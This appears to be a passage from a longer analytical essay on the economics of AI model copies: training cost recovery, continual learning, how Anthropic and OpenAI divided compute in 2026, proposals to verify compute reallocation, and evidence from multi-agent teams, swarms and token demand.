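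Halving the time a model earns money doubles the number of copies that must run at once to break even. In the earlier example, a $1 billion model with a margin of $5,000 a year on each copy needed 200,000 copy-years. Ignoring interest, that means running 200,000 copies at once if the model earns money for a year, 400,000 if it earns for six months and 600,000 if it earns for four months.

One reply is that a developer who expects a model to have a short life should spend less on training it. Suppose the $5,000 margin comes from work worth $20,000 a year and running costs of $15,000, and the value of the work is proportional to training spending to the power 0.25, as before. The table shows the effect of spending less or more than $1 billion.

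| Training spend | Value of a copy's work per year | Copies to break even in a year | Copies to break even in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $15,900 | 442,000 | 884,000 |
| $1 billion | $20,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| $2 billion | $23,800 | 228,000 | 455,000 |

Cutting the training budget to $400 million makes the problem worse. The value of a copy's work falls by only a fifth, but its running cost stays the same, so the margin per copy falls from $5,000 to about $900.

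The same thing holds for other numbers. With a training cost of T, an earning life of L years, a yearly value of V(T) for each copy's work and a running cost of c, the number of copies needed is

T ÷ [L × (V(T) − c)]

L multiplies the whole denominator, so it doesn't affect which T gives the smallest number. Halving L doubles that smallest number, even if the developer adjusts its training optimally. This would hold even if a model with less training were cheaper to run.

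The reply is correct for a developer that already has many customers. In the same example, a developer running a million copies makes the most profit by spending about $8.5 billion on training if the model lasts a year and $3.4 billion if it lasts six months. The model trained on the smaller budget does work worth about a fifth less per copy, and some copies may no longer be worth running. Fast obsolescence can therefore keep small developers out of the market, and lead large ones to spend less on training and run fewer copies.

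Developers don't know in advance how long customers will use a model, and a rival's release can shorten that time. A developer that plans to run 200,000 copies for a year but loses its customers after four months recovers only a third of its training cost.

### What a copy learns at work

A new copy has the knowledge in its weights and whatever text someone gives it. To learn about a particular employer, it reads instructions, files, past conversations or an earlier copy's notes. This reading serves as its on-the-job training, and the employer may have to pay for it again at the start of each session.

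Patel finds this kind of learning too weak for many jobs. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. When he asks models to pick the best clips from a transcript, he rates the results about seven out of ten, and he can't help the models improve over time as he would an employee.

Amodei replied that programmers rarely complain that a coding agent hasn't worked at the company for a year. A new employee may need six months to understand a large program, while a model can read it at the start of a session. Patel suspected that programming is a special case, because the code is a written record of most of what a worker needs to know. Most of what his editors know about his taste isn't written down.

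Both points seem partly right, and together they suggest that copies will be most useful where employers keep good records. Writing down what an experienced editor knows takes time, but every copy can then read it. This gives employers much more reason to keep such records than they had when each record would help train only a few people.

Amodei described learning from context as similar to human learning on the job, though a little weaker and more short-term. He said a context of a million tokens holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. But a model with the design of Llama 3 70B would need about 330 gigabytes of memory for a context that long, so the eight-GPU machine described earlier could hold only one copy with a full context.

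Models may also use long contexts badly. Patel said that context lengths had stayed about the same for roughly two years and that people report worse results with much longer contexts. Amodei considered this an engineering problem, caused partly by training models on shorter contexts than they later have to handle.

Many people in the field hope for continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after deployment. In February 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic was working on it and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He also thought AI might do most jobs without it. He guessed there was about an even chance that, within one to three years, an AI could match a video editor with six months' experience. Until developers solve continual learning, an agent's lasting memory is mostly text that it or its user has saved.

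Unlike a human worker's experience, saved text remains available after the worker is replaced, so a new model can read the old one's notes. But instructions that suited the old model may work less well with the new one, and customers have to test them again. OpenAI gives business customers access to older models for a limited period while they adapt their work and update their custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with a customer's own instructions and files.

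### Specialised versions

A customer can pay for extra training that puts material into the model's weights, instead of having every copy read it. This costs more at first, but the result is a file that any number of copies can use.

Suppose it costs 10 cents for a model to read a hospital's instructions and procedures at the start of each session, and $20,000 to train a specialised version that no longer needs them. The specialised version pays for itself after 200,000 sessions, which would take 200 days at a hospital with 1,000 sessions a day.

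Whether the training saves money then depends on how long the model stays in use. If a better model replaces it after four months, the hospital has saved about $12,000 and lost $8,000 overall. If it lasts 16 months, the hospital comes out about $29,000 ahead. Specialised weights usually work only with the model they came from, so the hospital must pay for training again when it switches, but it can give its written procedures to any model. Frequent model replacement therefore strengthens the case for teaching copies through text.

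A specialised version may also do better work, so the hospital could recover the training cost much sooner. If each session were worth 40 cents more and cost 10 cents less, the hospital would recover its $20,000 in 40 days. But if sessions shared a stored cache of the instructions, each would cost less than 10 cents to start, which would weaken the case for specialising.

### Sharing lessons or drifting apart

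If copies could pool what they learn, they would gain experience very quickly. Ten thousand copies working around the clock accumulate about 27 years of experience every day. A problem that one copy would meet once in 10,000 days would come up somewhere in the group on about 63 per cent of days, and after one copy had solved it, the others could use the solution.

Pooling experience would make each additional copy more valuable, because what it learned would help all the others. This benefit would shrink as the number of copies grew, since copies doing similar work mostly learn the same things. Even so, the developer with the most copies would have an advantage in training as well as in cost. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that continual learning could also make customers less willing to switch to another company. A model would then earn revenue for longer and need fewer copies to break even.

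Customers may not allow every copy to be trained on what individual copies learn on the job. A law firm would not want copies that work for its opponents to learn from its files, and a hospital has to protect its patients' records. Shared training would also spread a wrong lesson to every copy, whereas a mistake in one copy's notes stays with that copy.

If each copy instead learned separately by changing its own weights, the copies would diverge and lose much of the saving from sharing hardware. The eight-GPU machine can hold about 150 short conversations with a 70-billion-parameter model when the copies share weights, but only four if each copy has its own full set.

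A cheaper method is to leave the main weights alone and train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each customer or task. If an adapter were 1 per cent of the size of the model, the same machine could hold about 100 copies, each with its own adapter. Copies could then specialise without much more hardware, though a model may not learn as much through an adapter as through full training.

Keeping many versions adds labor costs as well as memory costs, because someone has to test each one, fix its faults and update it when the main model changes. In its *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said it was retiring old models partly to make its service more reliable and choosing a model simpler.

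An owner should therefore update the shared model when a lesson, such as a better way to find errors in a program, is useful to most customers and contains nothing private. A separate version makes more sense when customers need different behaviour or their data must stay apart, provided they use it enough to recover the cost of the extra training before the next model arrives. For a customer with only a few sessions a day, a page of instructions is usually enough.

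## How AI companies divided their compute in 2026

A developer that has to replace its models every few months needs a lot of compute for research, and chips used to develop the next model can't run copies of the current one at the same time. For years outsiders could only estimate how developers divided their compute between research and running models. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic published some of its figures, first in a proposal for monitoring AI progress and then in the documents for its public share offering.

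### What counts as research compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, covers how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

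From 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research and development compute and AI-driven research about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The two categories may overlap, since AI agents can work on safety. Because both figures are shares of research and development compute, they don't show how much compute went to customers. The 12 per cent figure is also a poor guide to the number of research agents, because it may include compute for the experiments agents start as well as for running the agents themselves.

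*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) divides all of a company's compute into categories. The table shows the paper's example of a company that is not trying to slow down.

| Category | Contents | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Use through apps, coding tools and the API | 19% |
| Customer use trained on | The part of customers' use that helps to improve later models | 2% |
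| Capabilities R&D | Training, data work, experiments and the company's own use of models for these | 64% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | Research that does very little to make models more capable | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Monitors that check for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | Spare machines, downtime and racks not yet in use | 7% |

In this illustrative example, non-capabilities research takes 4 of the 68 points of research compute, or about 6 per cent, which is consistent with Anthropic's safety figure.

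AI companies use a lot of their research compute to run their own models. Dean and Larsen call this "internal inference" and divide it between the two research categories. It includes evaluations, coding agents and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Final training runs, by contrast, accounted for less than a tenth of spending on research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

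A company can run many copies for its own use, each generating tokens slowly. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological data, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Each agent averaged about three tokens a second, compared with 116 in the release-day calculation.

### Anthropic's spending on customers and research

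Anthropic filed the registration document for its share sale, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the compute went to research, and less than a third served customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

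Anthropic's cost of revenue, which is what it spent to supply the things it sold, gives a more exact figure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this was $2.4 billion, or about 27 per cent of the compute and infrastructure bill. The other $6.5 billion, or 73 per cent, paid mostly for research. Kahn also puts research computing at $9.7 billion, but that is more than Anthropic's whole compute bill and probably includes salaries.

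The 27 per cent figure is a rough estimate. Cost of revenue can include non-compute costs such as customer support, which would make the true share lower. The share would be higher if Anthropic counts the cost of serving free users elsewhere, or if Amazon, Google and Microsoft pay for some of the chips when they sell Claude through their own cloud services.

At the $1 an hour per copy used in an earlier example, $2.4 billion would pay for about 550,000 copies running around the clock for six months. Revenue is a poor guide to how quickly that number grew, because first-half revenue was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while the cost of supplying it rose only by a factor of about 2.4. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in about $6.80, up from $1.14. If the cost of running a copy was the same in both years, Anthropic was running about 2.4 times as many copies for its customers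 as a year earlier.

### OpenAI and other developers

Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's Epoch AI analysis, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

The best figure for OpenAI's split is still the estimate that inference used about 44 per cent of its chips in late 2025. The reconstruction of GPT-5's finances by Sevilla and colleagues gives the same share, with $4 billion spent on inference and $5 billion on research in the four months before. This only weakly confirms the estimate, because both estimates come from Epoch AI and the $5 billion may include more than compute.

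The table also includes Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts before selling shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they rely on press reports of the company's projections.

| Developer and period | Research and other compute | Running models for users | Share for users |
|---|---|---|---|
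| OpenAI, late 2025 | about 620,000 H100-equivalents | about 480,000 H100-equivalents | 44% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion | 27% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

Free users may explain much of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. They accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of OpenAI's inference spending during GPT-5's four months. If Anthropic's cost of revenue leaves out free users, the comparable share for OpenAI is only 22 to 27 per cent.

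MiniMax and Z.ai had few customers for the amount of research they did. MiniMax spent 2.7 times its revenue on research compute, and Z.ai spent nearly seven times its revenue. A developer needs about the same amount of research to build a good model whether it has a thousand customers or a million, so small developers will usually use a low share of their compute to serve users.

### Testing the prediction of an equal split

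Erdil calculates that a developer should use equal amounts of compute for training and inference if an order of magnitude of one can replace an order of magnitude of the other. OpenAI's split of 56 to 44 is close to equal, but Anthropic's 2026 split of 73 to 27 is not, and the Chinese companies' splits are even less equal.

A different exchange rate could in principle explain Anthropic's split, but it would have to be higher than any in the 2023 estimates. Under Erdil's formula, a research share of 73 per cent is the cheapest choice if one order of magnitude of training compute replaces about 2.7 orders of magnitude of inference compute, whereas the highest 2023 estimate was two.

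Growth is a better explanation, because the calculation compares a model's development with all its later use, while a company's accounts compare spending in the same months. Suppose a developer always spends as much on development as it will spend on inference six months later. If its inference compute quadruples each year, it doubles in six months, so development takes twice as much compute as inference, or 67 per cent of the total. Anthropic's cost of revenue grew more slowly than that, and with growth of 2.4 times a year, development would take about 61 per cent.

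Growth can account for roughly half to three-quarters of the gap between an equal split and Anthropic's research share of 73 per cent. But it makes OpenAI look less typical, because with threefold growth and the same delay, OpenAI's research share would be 63 per cent, compared with the estimated 56.

The calculation leaves out another reason for Anthropic to do research, which is to stay ahead of its rivals. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the core of the business plan is AI that improves AI, and the company warns that it will lose to competitors if it fails at this.

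The result of the test also depends heavily on what counts as training. If final training runs took a tenth of Anthropic's research compute, the most they took in 2025, they would use about 7 per cent of all its compute, or about a quarter as much as serving customers. If half of the research compute went to running models, inference of all kinds would take about 63 per cent of the total. Erdil's calculation requires counting compute by its purpose, so a model's practice attempts during reinforcement learning count as training. But those attempts also involve running copies of the model, so an estimate of the number of copies based only on the 27 per cent of compute that serves customers would be too low.

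### Paying for chips in advance

Developers commit to much of their compute years before they know how many copies customers will want. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors promised to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up only to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic defaults, the chip designer Broadcom will cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit.

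The buildings have separate contracts. At Lake Mariner, one of five sites where developers are building data centres for Anthropic, the cloud company Fluidstack has taken an initial ten-year lease and will supply the space to Anthropic. The building may therefore stay in use longer than the chips, which may themselves outlast several generations of models.

By November 2026, Anthropic's commitments came to about $895.4 billion, according to Sacra. About half falls due before 2031, including $69.8 billion within a year of 30 September. That $69.8 billion is around 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter compute spending, so it has already committed to a large expansion. OpenAI similarly expects to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, according to Long Yue in *IPO前的军备竞赛* ("The arms race before the IPO").

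Anthropic could avoid paying some of this money. Kahn reports that at least $475 billion of its commitments were for cloud computing and that it must pay much of that regardless of use, but does not give an exact share. One exception is a contract with SpaceX, which costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The total could reach $45 billion, about 5 per cent of all the commitments, but Long notes that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could leave by paying for three more months. Other contracts may have similar clauses, so $895.4 billion is best read as an upper limit.

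At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's customers had committed to spend $13.8 billion that the company had not yet earned as revenue, a fifth of what it owed for compute over the next year. About 79 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 depended on how much customers used its models, and many can cut their use or leave with little notice.

Sacra's figures show that $21.9 billion of Anthropic's $23.3 billion loss in the third quarter came from changes in the value of notes and other financial instruments. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) therefore seems wrong to attribute the loss largely to computing costs. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, enough to cover two years of payments at the next year's rate.

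When a company leases chips on a fixed contract, the cost of running an extra copy depends on whether it has spare chips. Suppose a company leases chips for $10 billion a year and can run a million copies on them, an average of $10,000 each. If customers want only 600,000, another copy costs little more than electricity, because the company owes the lease payments either way. It therefore gains from almost any use of the spare chips, such as free accounts, discounted access or more research. Once all the chips are in use, an extra copy must displace another copy or some research, unless the company buys more compute.

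Anthropic appears to have had few usable chips sitting idle in 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending was not buying the industry enough compute to meet demand. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter, about half of its $9.9 billion total. Anthropic acknowledged that this compute cost "significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. A company with many usable chips idle would have little reason to pay that premium.

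The premium for short-term compute helped raise compute costs from 48 to 58 per cent of revenue in one quarter. If short-term compute cost 50 per cent more, the half of Anthropic's compute spending that went on it would have bought only about 41 per cent of the company's compute. An extra copy would then have cost about 25 per cent more than the average copy.

Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper capacity as new data centres open. If demand grows more slowly than that capacity, the cost of an extra copy could fall from above average to almost nothing, even with the same model and chips.

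### Moving compute from research to customers

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies could slow AI development by moving compute out of capabilities research. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66 per cent of compute to 20 per cent, while serving customers rises to 51 per cent. The 66 per cent includes the two percentage points of customer use that feed into later models. The company would still owe rent on its chips, but it could earn money from more of them.

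Before the change, serving customers took 21 per cent of the compute, so afterwards the same chips could run about 2.4 times as many copies for customers. A company with enough chips to run two million copies in total would go from 420,000 serving customers to just over a million. Starting from Anthropic's 27 per cent, the number would grow by a factor of 1.9. These figures are the most the chips could run, and the company would still need enough customers to use the extra copies.

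The total number of copies would rise by less, because companies also run copies for research. If a fraction f of capabilities research compute is used to run models, customer and research copies together would use 21 + 64f per cent of all compute before the change and 51 + 20f per cent after it. If f is a half, their share would rise from 53 to 61 per cent, which means about 15 per cent more copies. If f is above about 0.68, the number of copies would fall. The main effect of the shift would be to move copies from improving AI to doing jobs for customers.

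The effect on research could be large. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in research compute explains much of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. By his calculation, AI itself accounts for less than half of the speed-up, compared with METR's estimate of 80 per cent. This would favour rules that limit research compute. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

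labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour stayed the same, cutting research compute from 66 to 20 per cent of the total would slow progress to about 58 per cent of its former speed. But AI agents do some of the labour, and they need research compute too. If labour fell in the same proportion as research compute, progress would slow to 30 per cent of its former speed. The exponents in the formula behind these estimates are uncertain, though Tadepalli says his main conclusion doesn't depend on this formula.

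Slower research would eventually limit the number of copies too, because some research lets each chip run more of them. Suppose research normally lets each chip run four times as many customer copies every year, and progress slows to 58 per cent of its former speed. The company would start with 2.4 times as many customer copies as it otherwise would, but would lose this advantage after about a year and a half.

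Dean and Larsen want a company to log every job on its chips, including the user, model, data and chip-hours, to verify that it had moved its compute. AI systems and people would sort the jobs into categories. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the results.

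Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown. Companies would have strong reasons to cheat, and executives could lie or fail to notice that their own staff were hiding research. Capabilities research is also hard to define, because safety work often makes models more useful. They count any work that improves capabilities at all as capabilities research, so a company could decide many borderline cases in its own favour. Auditors also cannot read customers' conversations when a contract forbids the company to keep them.

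A company could also do research on chips outside the log. There are many of these, since even OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20 per cent for capabilities research might really be using 26 per cent, which is almost a third more.

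## When one more copy is worth running

Chips limit how many copies can run, but another copy is worth running only if its work is worth more than the computing it uses. The first copies usually go to the most valuable work, so later ones add less. How quickly this added value falls depends on whether the copies share one job or do separate ones.

### Why the last copy adds less than the first

Some steps of a job can't begin until others finish. If a share s of the work must happen in sequence and N copies divide the rest equally, they finish faster than one copy by a factor of

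1 ÷ [s + (1 − s) ÷ N]

This is Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl presented in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer. However large N gets, the factor can't exceed 1 ÷ s. In *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, mempko explains that if 5 per cent of the work is sequential, the job can go at most 20 times as fast. The table applies this to a project that would take one copy 1,000 hours, including 50 hours of sequential steps.

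| Copies | Hours to finish | Times as fast | Time saved by one more copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 475 hours |
| 10 | 145 | 6.9 | 8.6 hours |
| 100 | 59.5 | 16.8 | 5.6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 51 | 19.6 | 3.4 seconds |

Amdahl's law limits speed more than it raises costs. An operator running 100 copies can switch off 99 of them during the sequential steps, whereas an employer with 100 people on the project would have to pay 99 of them to wait. The project therefore still takes about 1,000 copy-hours of computing, with an average of only 17 copies running at a time.

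One copy running ten times as fast would finish in 100 hours, while ten copies at normal speed would need 145, because the fast copy also speeds up the sequential steps. But the same chips usually produce fewer tokens in total when they serve each user faster, so each token costs more.

Copies can also waste effort by repeating each other's work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a factory with twice the inputs can at least make twice as much of everything, whereas a second copy of the same research paper is worthless. If 100 copies each pick one of 100 research directions at random, they will cover about 63 directions, and another 100 copies will add only about 23. Copies of one model may do worse than random because they tend to favour the same ideas. Trammell suggests that Einstein and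 Bohr together may have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

Assigning each copy a different direction avoids the repetition, but then someone has to make the assignments and combine the results. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that such coordination costs limit how finely people divide their work more often than market size does. Suppose each copy does $100 of work a day and costs $20 to run, and every pair of copies must exchange messages that cost $2 a day. The second copy adds $98 of work after messages. The 41st must exchange messages with 40 others, so it adds only $20, which just covers its running cost. If each copy instead reported to a single coordinator for $10 a day, each would add $90, and the team could keep growing until the coordinator had too much to read. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible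 organizational principles* (2025) similarly recommends judging agent systems by comparing designs that differ by one agent.

Trammell calls the tools and methods for dividing, coordinating and combining research "parallelization technology". At any moment, they allow only a certain number of researchers to work productively. He expects AI to raise that number sharply at first, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and share their notes. After that, the number of AI researchers could still grow faster than the number who can work productively. Karnofsky's loop, in which more copies produce more ideas, which in turn lead to more copies, would then run more slowly or even settle into steady growth. Trammell acknowledges that researchers have barely studied how fast parallelization technology improves.

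Adding copies lowers the price of what they produce, even if the copies never need to coordinate. Suppose a company runs a million copies that each earn $5 an hour, and adding 100,000 more would lower the rate to $4.60 for all of them. Total revenue would rise from $5 million an hour to $5.06 million, so each new copy would add only 60 cents an hour. A small competitor adding copies could ignore most of this effect, because the lower price would mainly reduce the large company's revenue.

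### Experiments with teams of agents

Anthropic's Claude Research, introduced in 2025, uses several copies of Claude to investigate one question. Anthropic reported that such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, a figure cited in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). If an ordinary answer costs two cents, an answer from several copies costs about 30 cents at the same price per token, so it has to be worth at least 28 cents more. A better answer could easily be worth that to an investor choosing a stock, but probably not to someone choosing a film.

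Kim and colleagues ran a larger comparison of 260 combinations of model, task and team design. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing, planning in a game and software engineering. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked independently, agents that reported to a coordinator, agents that talked to each other, and agents that did both of the last two. All had the same tools, instructions and total compute.

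The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can study different parts of a question separately, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On web browsing, agents that talked to each other scored 9.2 per cent higher. In the planning game, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Teams were also less effective on jobs that required many tools, because each agent had too small a share of the tokens to use the tools well.

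Teams without a coordinator also let more mistakes through. By the study's measure, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work before combining it.

Adding agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time, which suggests that teams will become less useful for any given task as models improve. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains just 37 per cent of the variation in performance. However, the same statistical model correctly predicted the best team design for 87 per cent of new combinations.

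The experiment fixed total compute, so each agent in a larger team had less. That makes it a good test of how to divide a budget, but a company with idle chips could give each new agent a full budget, and the losses would probably be smaller. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives another reason to expect better results from later teams: many existing teams relied on elaborate instructions to models, and developers were likely to start training models to cooperate.

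*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens agent teams of different sizes used to build applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that, so going from 8 agents to 16 more than doubled the team's total. A smaller team may still use fewer tokens in total, and a larger one may finish sooner, so eight is not necessarily the best size.

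### Three ways to use the same compute

An operator with 100 copy-hours can run 100 copies for an hour, either on separate tasks or all on the same one, or run one copy on a single task for 100 hours.

Suppose each task is a hard problem that a copy has a 10 per cent chance of solving in an hour. If the 100 copies work on separate problems, they will solve ten on average. If they all work independently on the same problem, they will almost certainly solve it, but no others. The operator should spread the copies out unless that problem is worth about ten times as much as each of the others, or there are too few other problems worth solving.

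A single task can be given to many copies, or to one copy with more time. One copy keeps everything it has learned in the same context and doesn't have to exchange messages, which is a big advantage when each step depends on the last. This is consistent with the planning results, where a single agent with the whole budget beat every team. Several copies are more useful when the task can be split into parts or the answer is needed quickly. One copy also gains less from each additional hour of thinking, and 100 hours of work may not fit in its context.

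Additional copies are therefore most worth running on separate tasks. A thousand customers can each use an agent without the agents coordinating, so Amdahl's law and messaging overhead don't limit the total number of copies, though falling prices for the agents' work eventually do.

### The argument over agent swarms

Some forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that millions of copies working in parallel will solve problems that one copy can't. Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mainly add speed. In his reading of the experiments, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless agents get much better at dividing up those problems.

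In one of his examples, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If each tenfold increase in tokens went with the same percentage increase in experiments, that increase would be about 25 per cent. But experiments also need chips, so a shortage of research compute could limit their number however useful the agents were. The tokens may also have gone into designing better experiments or analysing the results, which a count of experiments would not measure.

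Naam acknowledges there is less experimental data than he would like and says he will revise his view as more arrives. His comparison also extrapolates the experimental curves to a billion agents, far more than anyone has tested.

The most prominent success for a swarm came in September 2026, a month before Naam's post. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, which had been an open question for about 90 years. OpenAI says it used 10,000 agents (TechSpot, *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, 2026), which took 88 hours, sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens.

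If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens a second. At that speed, a single copy would have needed 100 years to write as much as the swarm did. Even if 99 per cent of the swarm's work was wasted, a single copy would have needed a year to do the useful part. A swarm can therefore be worth running when the answer is urgent, even if most of its work is wasted.

OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they tried in that effort. Willison (2026), in a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that these tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share comes to about $6.5 million, more than the problem's $1 million prize, although the scientific value of the proof and the publicity may have been worth far more.

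The proof shows that a very large team of agents can solve an extremely hard problem, but OpenAI has not published a comparison with a smaller team or a single agent. OpenAI also used a new model, which it described as a "step change in performance". Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on related problems with ordinary AI tools for almost a year, and had a breakthrough two weeks before OpenAI's agents started. Their work suggests that progress was possible without a swarm, though the swarm was much faster.

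A month later, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits an internal frontier model and links to the Navier–Stokes announcement, so the model was probably the one used for Navier–Stokes or a closely related one. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that this time, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each result took 1 million to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000.

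Those figures leave out the cost of failed attempts, which matters a lot when a company tries many problems. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, made the same point about ten earlier OpenAI results, which cost less than $2,000 each but came without a count of failed attempts. In October, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each failure cost as much as a success, the total was $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 results.

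Separate agents produced hundreds of results at a much lower cost than the swarm effort, but they did not replace it for the hardest problems. One of the biggest results in the October release, on a function that describes how prime numbers are spaced, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer from this that it used far more compute.

Naam's argument works better as a warning about research forecasts than as a reason to expect few copies. If he is right, running ten times as many copies on the same few problems won't produce ten times as many breakthroughs. But a developer could still run those copies for customers with separate problems, and the October results suggest that one agent is often enough for each problem.

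### Evidence on demand

Whether there is enough work for more copies depends on how fast demand grows relative to the supply of computing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated the output of the world's NVIDIA Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 if they ran Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI. They could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with about 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000, which are more typical of long coding sessions. Both numbers were growing by a factor of 3.4 a year.

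Epoch AI estimated demand from several indirect measures. Google and the industry as a whole were each processing about ten times as many tokens as a year earlier. Meta's 85,000 employees had used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and some Apple engineers could reportedly spend $300 a day on AI. If every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as people at these companies, those engineers alone would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could easily meet that demand if requests were short, but might fall far below it if they were long.

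If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples each year. Demand that started at a quarter of supply would equal supply in about 15 months.

The growth figures are weaker evidence of a shortage than they seem, because they count tokens that companies processed, and companies can't process more tokens than the available chips allow. Use can outgrow chip capacity only if companies put idle chips to work, run smaller models or serve models more efficiently. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know which models produced the tokens, and that its estimate of supply leaves out rapid improvements in efficiency.

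OpenRouter passes requests from developers and companies to models from dozens of laboratories. It classifies each customer account key by its behaviour, such as how often it uses tools. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), keys that behaved like agents sent 79 per cent of tokens in November 2026, up from 19 per cent in December 2025.

Agents accounted for a smaller share of spending, 54 per cent, and made only 21 per cent of requests. They resend instructions, files and earlier results at every step, so their average request in October carried 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a person's. About 99 per cent of those tokens were input, much of which the model could read from a cache with little computing. Agents' share of spending is therefore probably a better guide to how much computing they use than their share of tokens.

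These figures also give a rough count of working copies. OpenRouter handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November. If 79 per cent came from agents and requests were as long as in October, agents made about 3,800 requests a second. At 1 per cent output, each request produced about 860 tokens, which takes 17 seconds at 50 tokens a second. About 65,000 agents would therefore have been writing at any moment. Rounding in the 1 per cent figure alone could make the true number up to 50 per cent higher or lower.

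OpenRouter's traffic is a small and unusual part of the market. It excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and its 250 trillion tokens a week are less than a tenth of an industry total that Epoch AI cited in May. Its customers also use many cheap open models, which handled 78 per cent of tokens in late November but accounted for only about a quarter of spending. So agents' share of all AI use could be much lower than 79 per cent.

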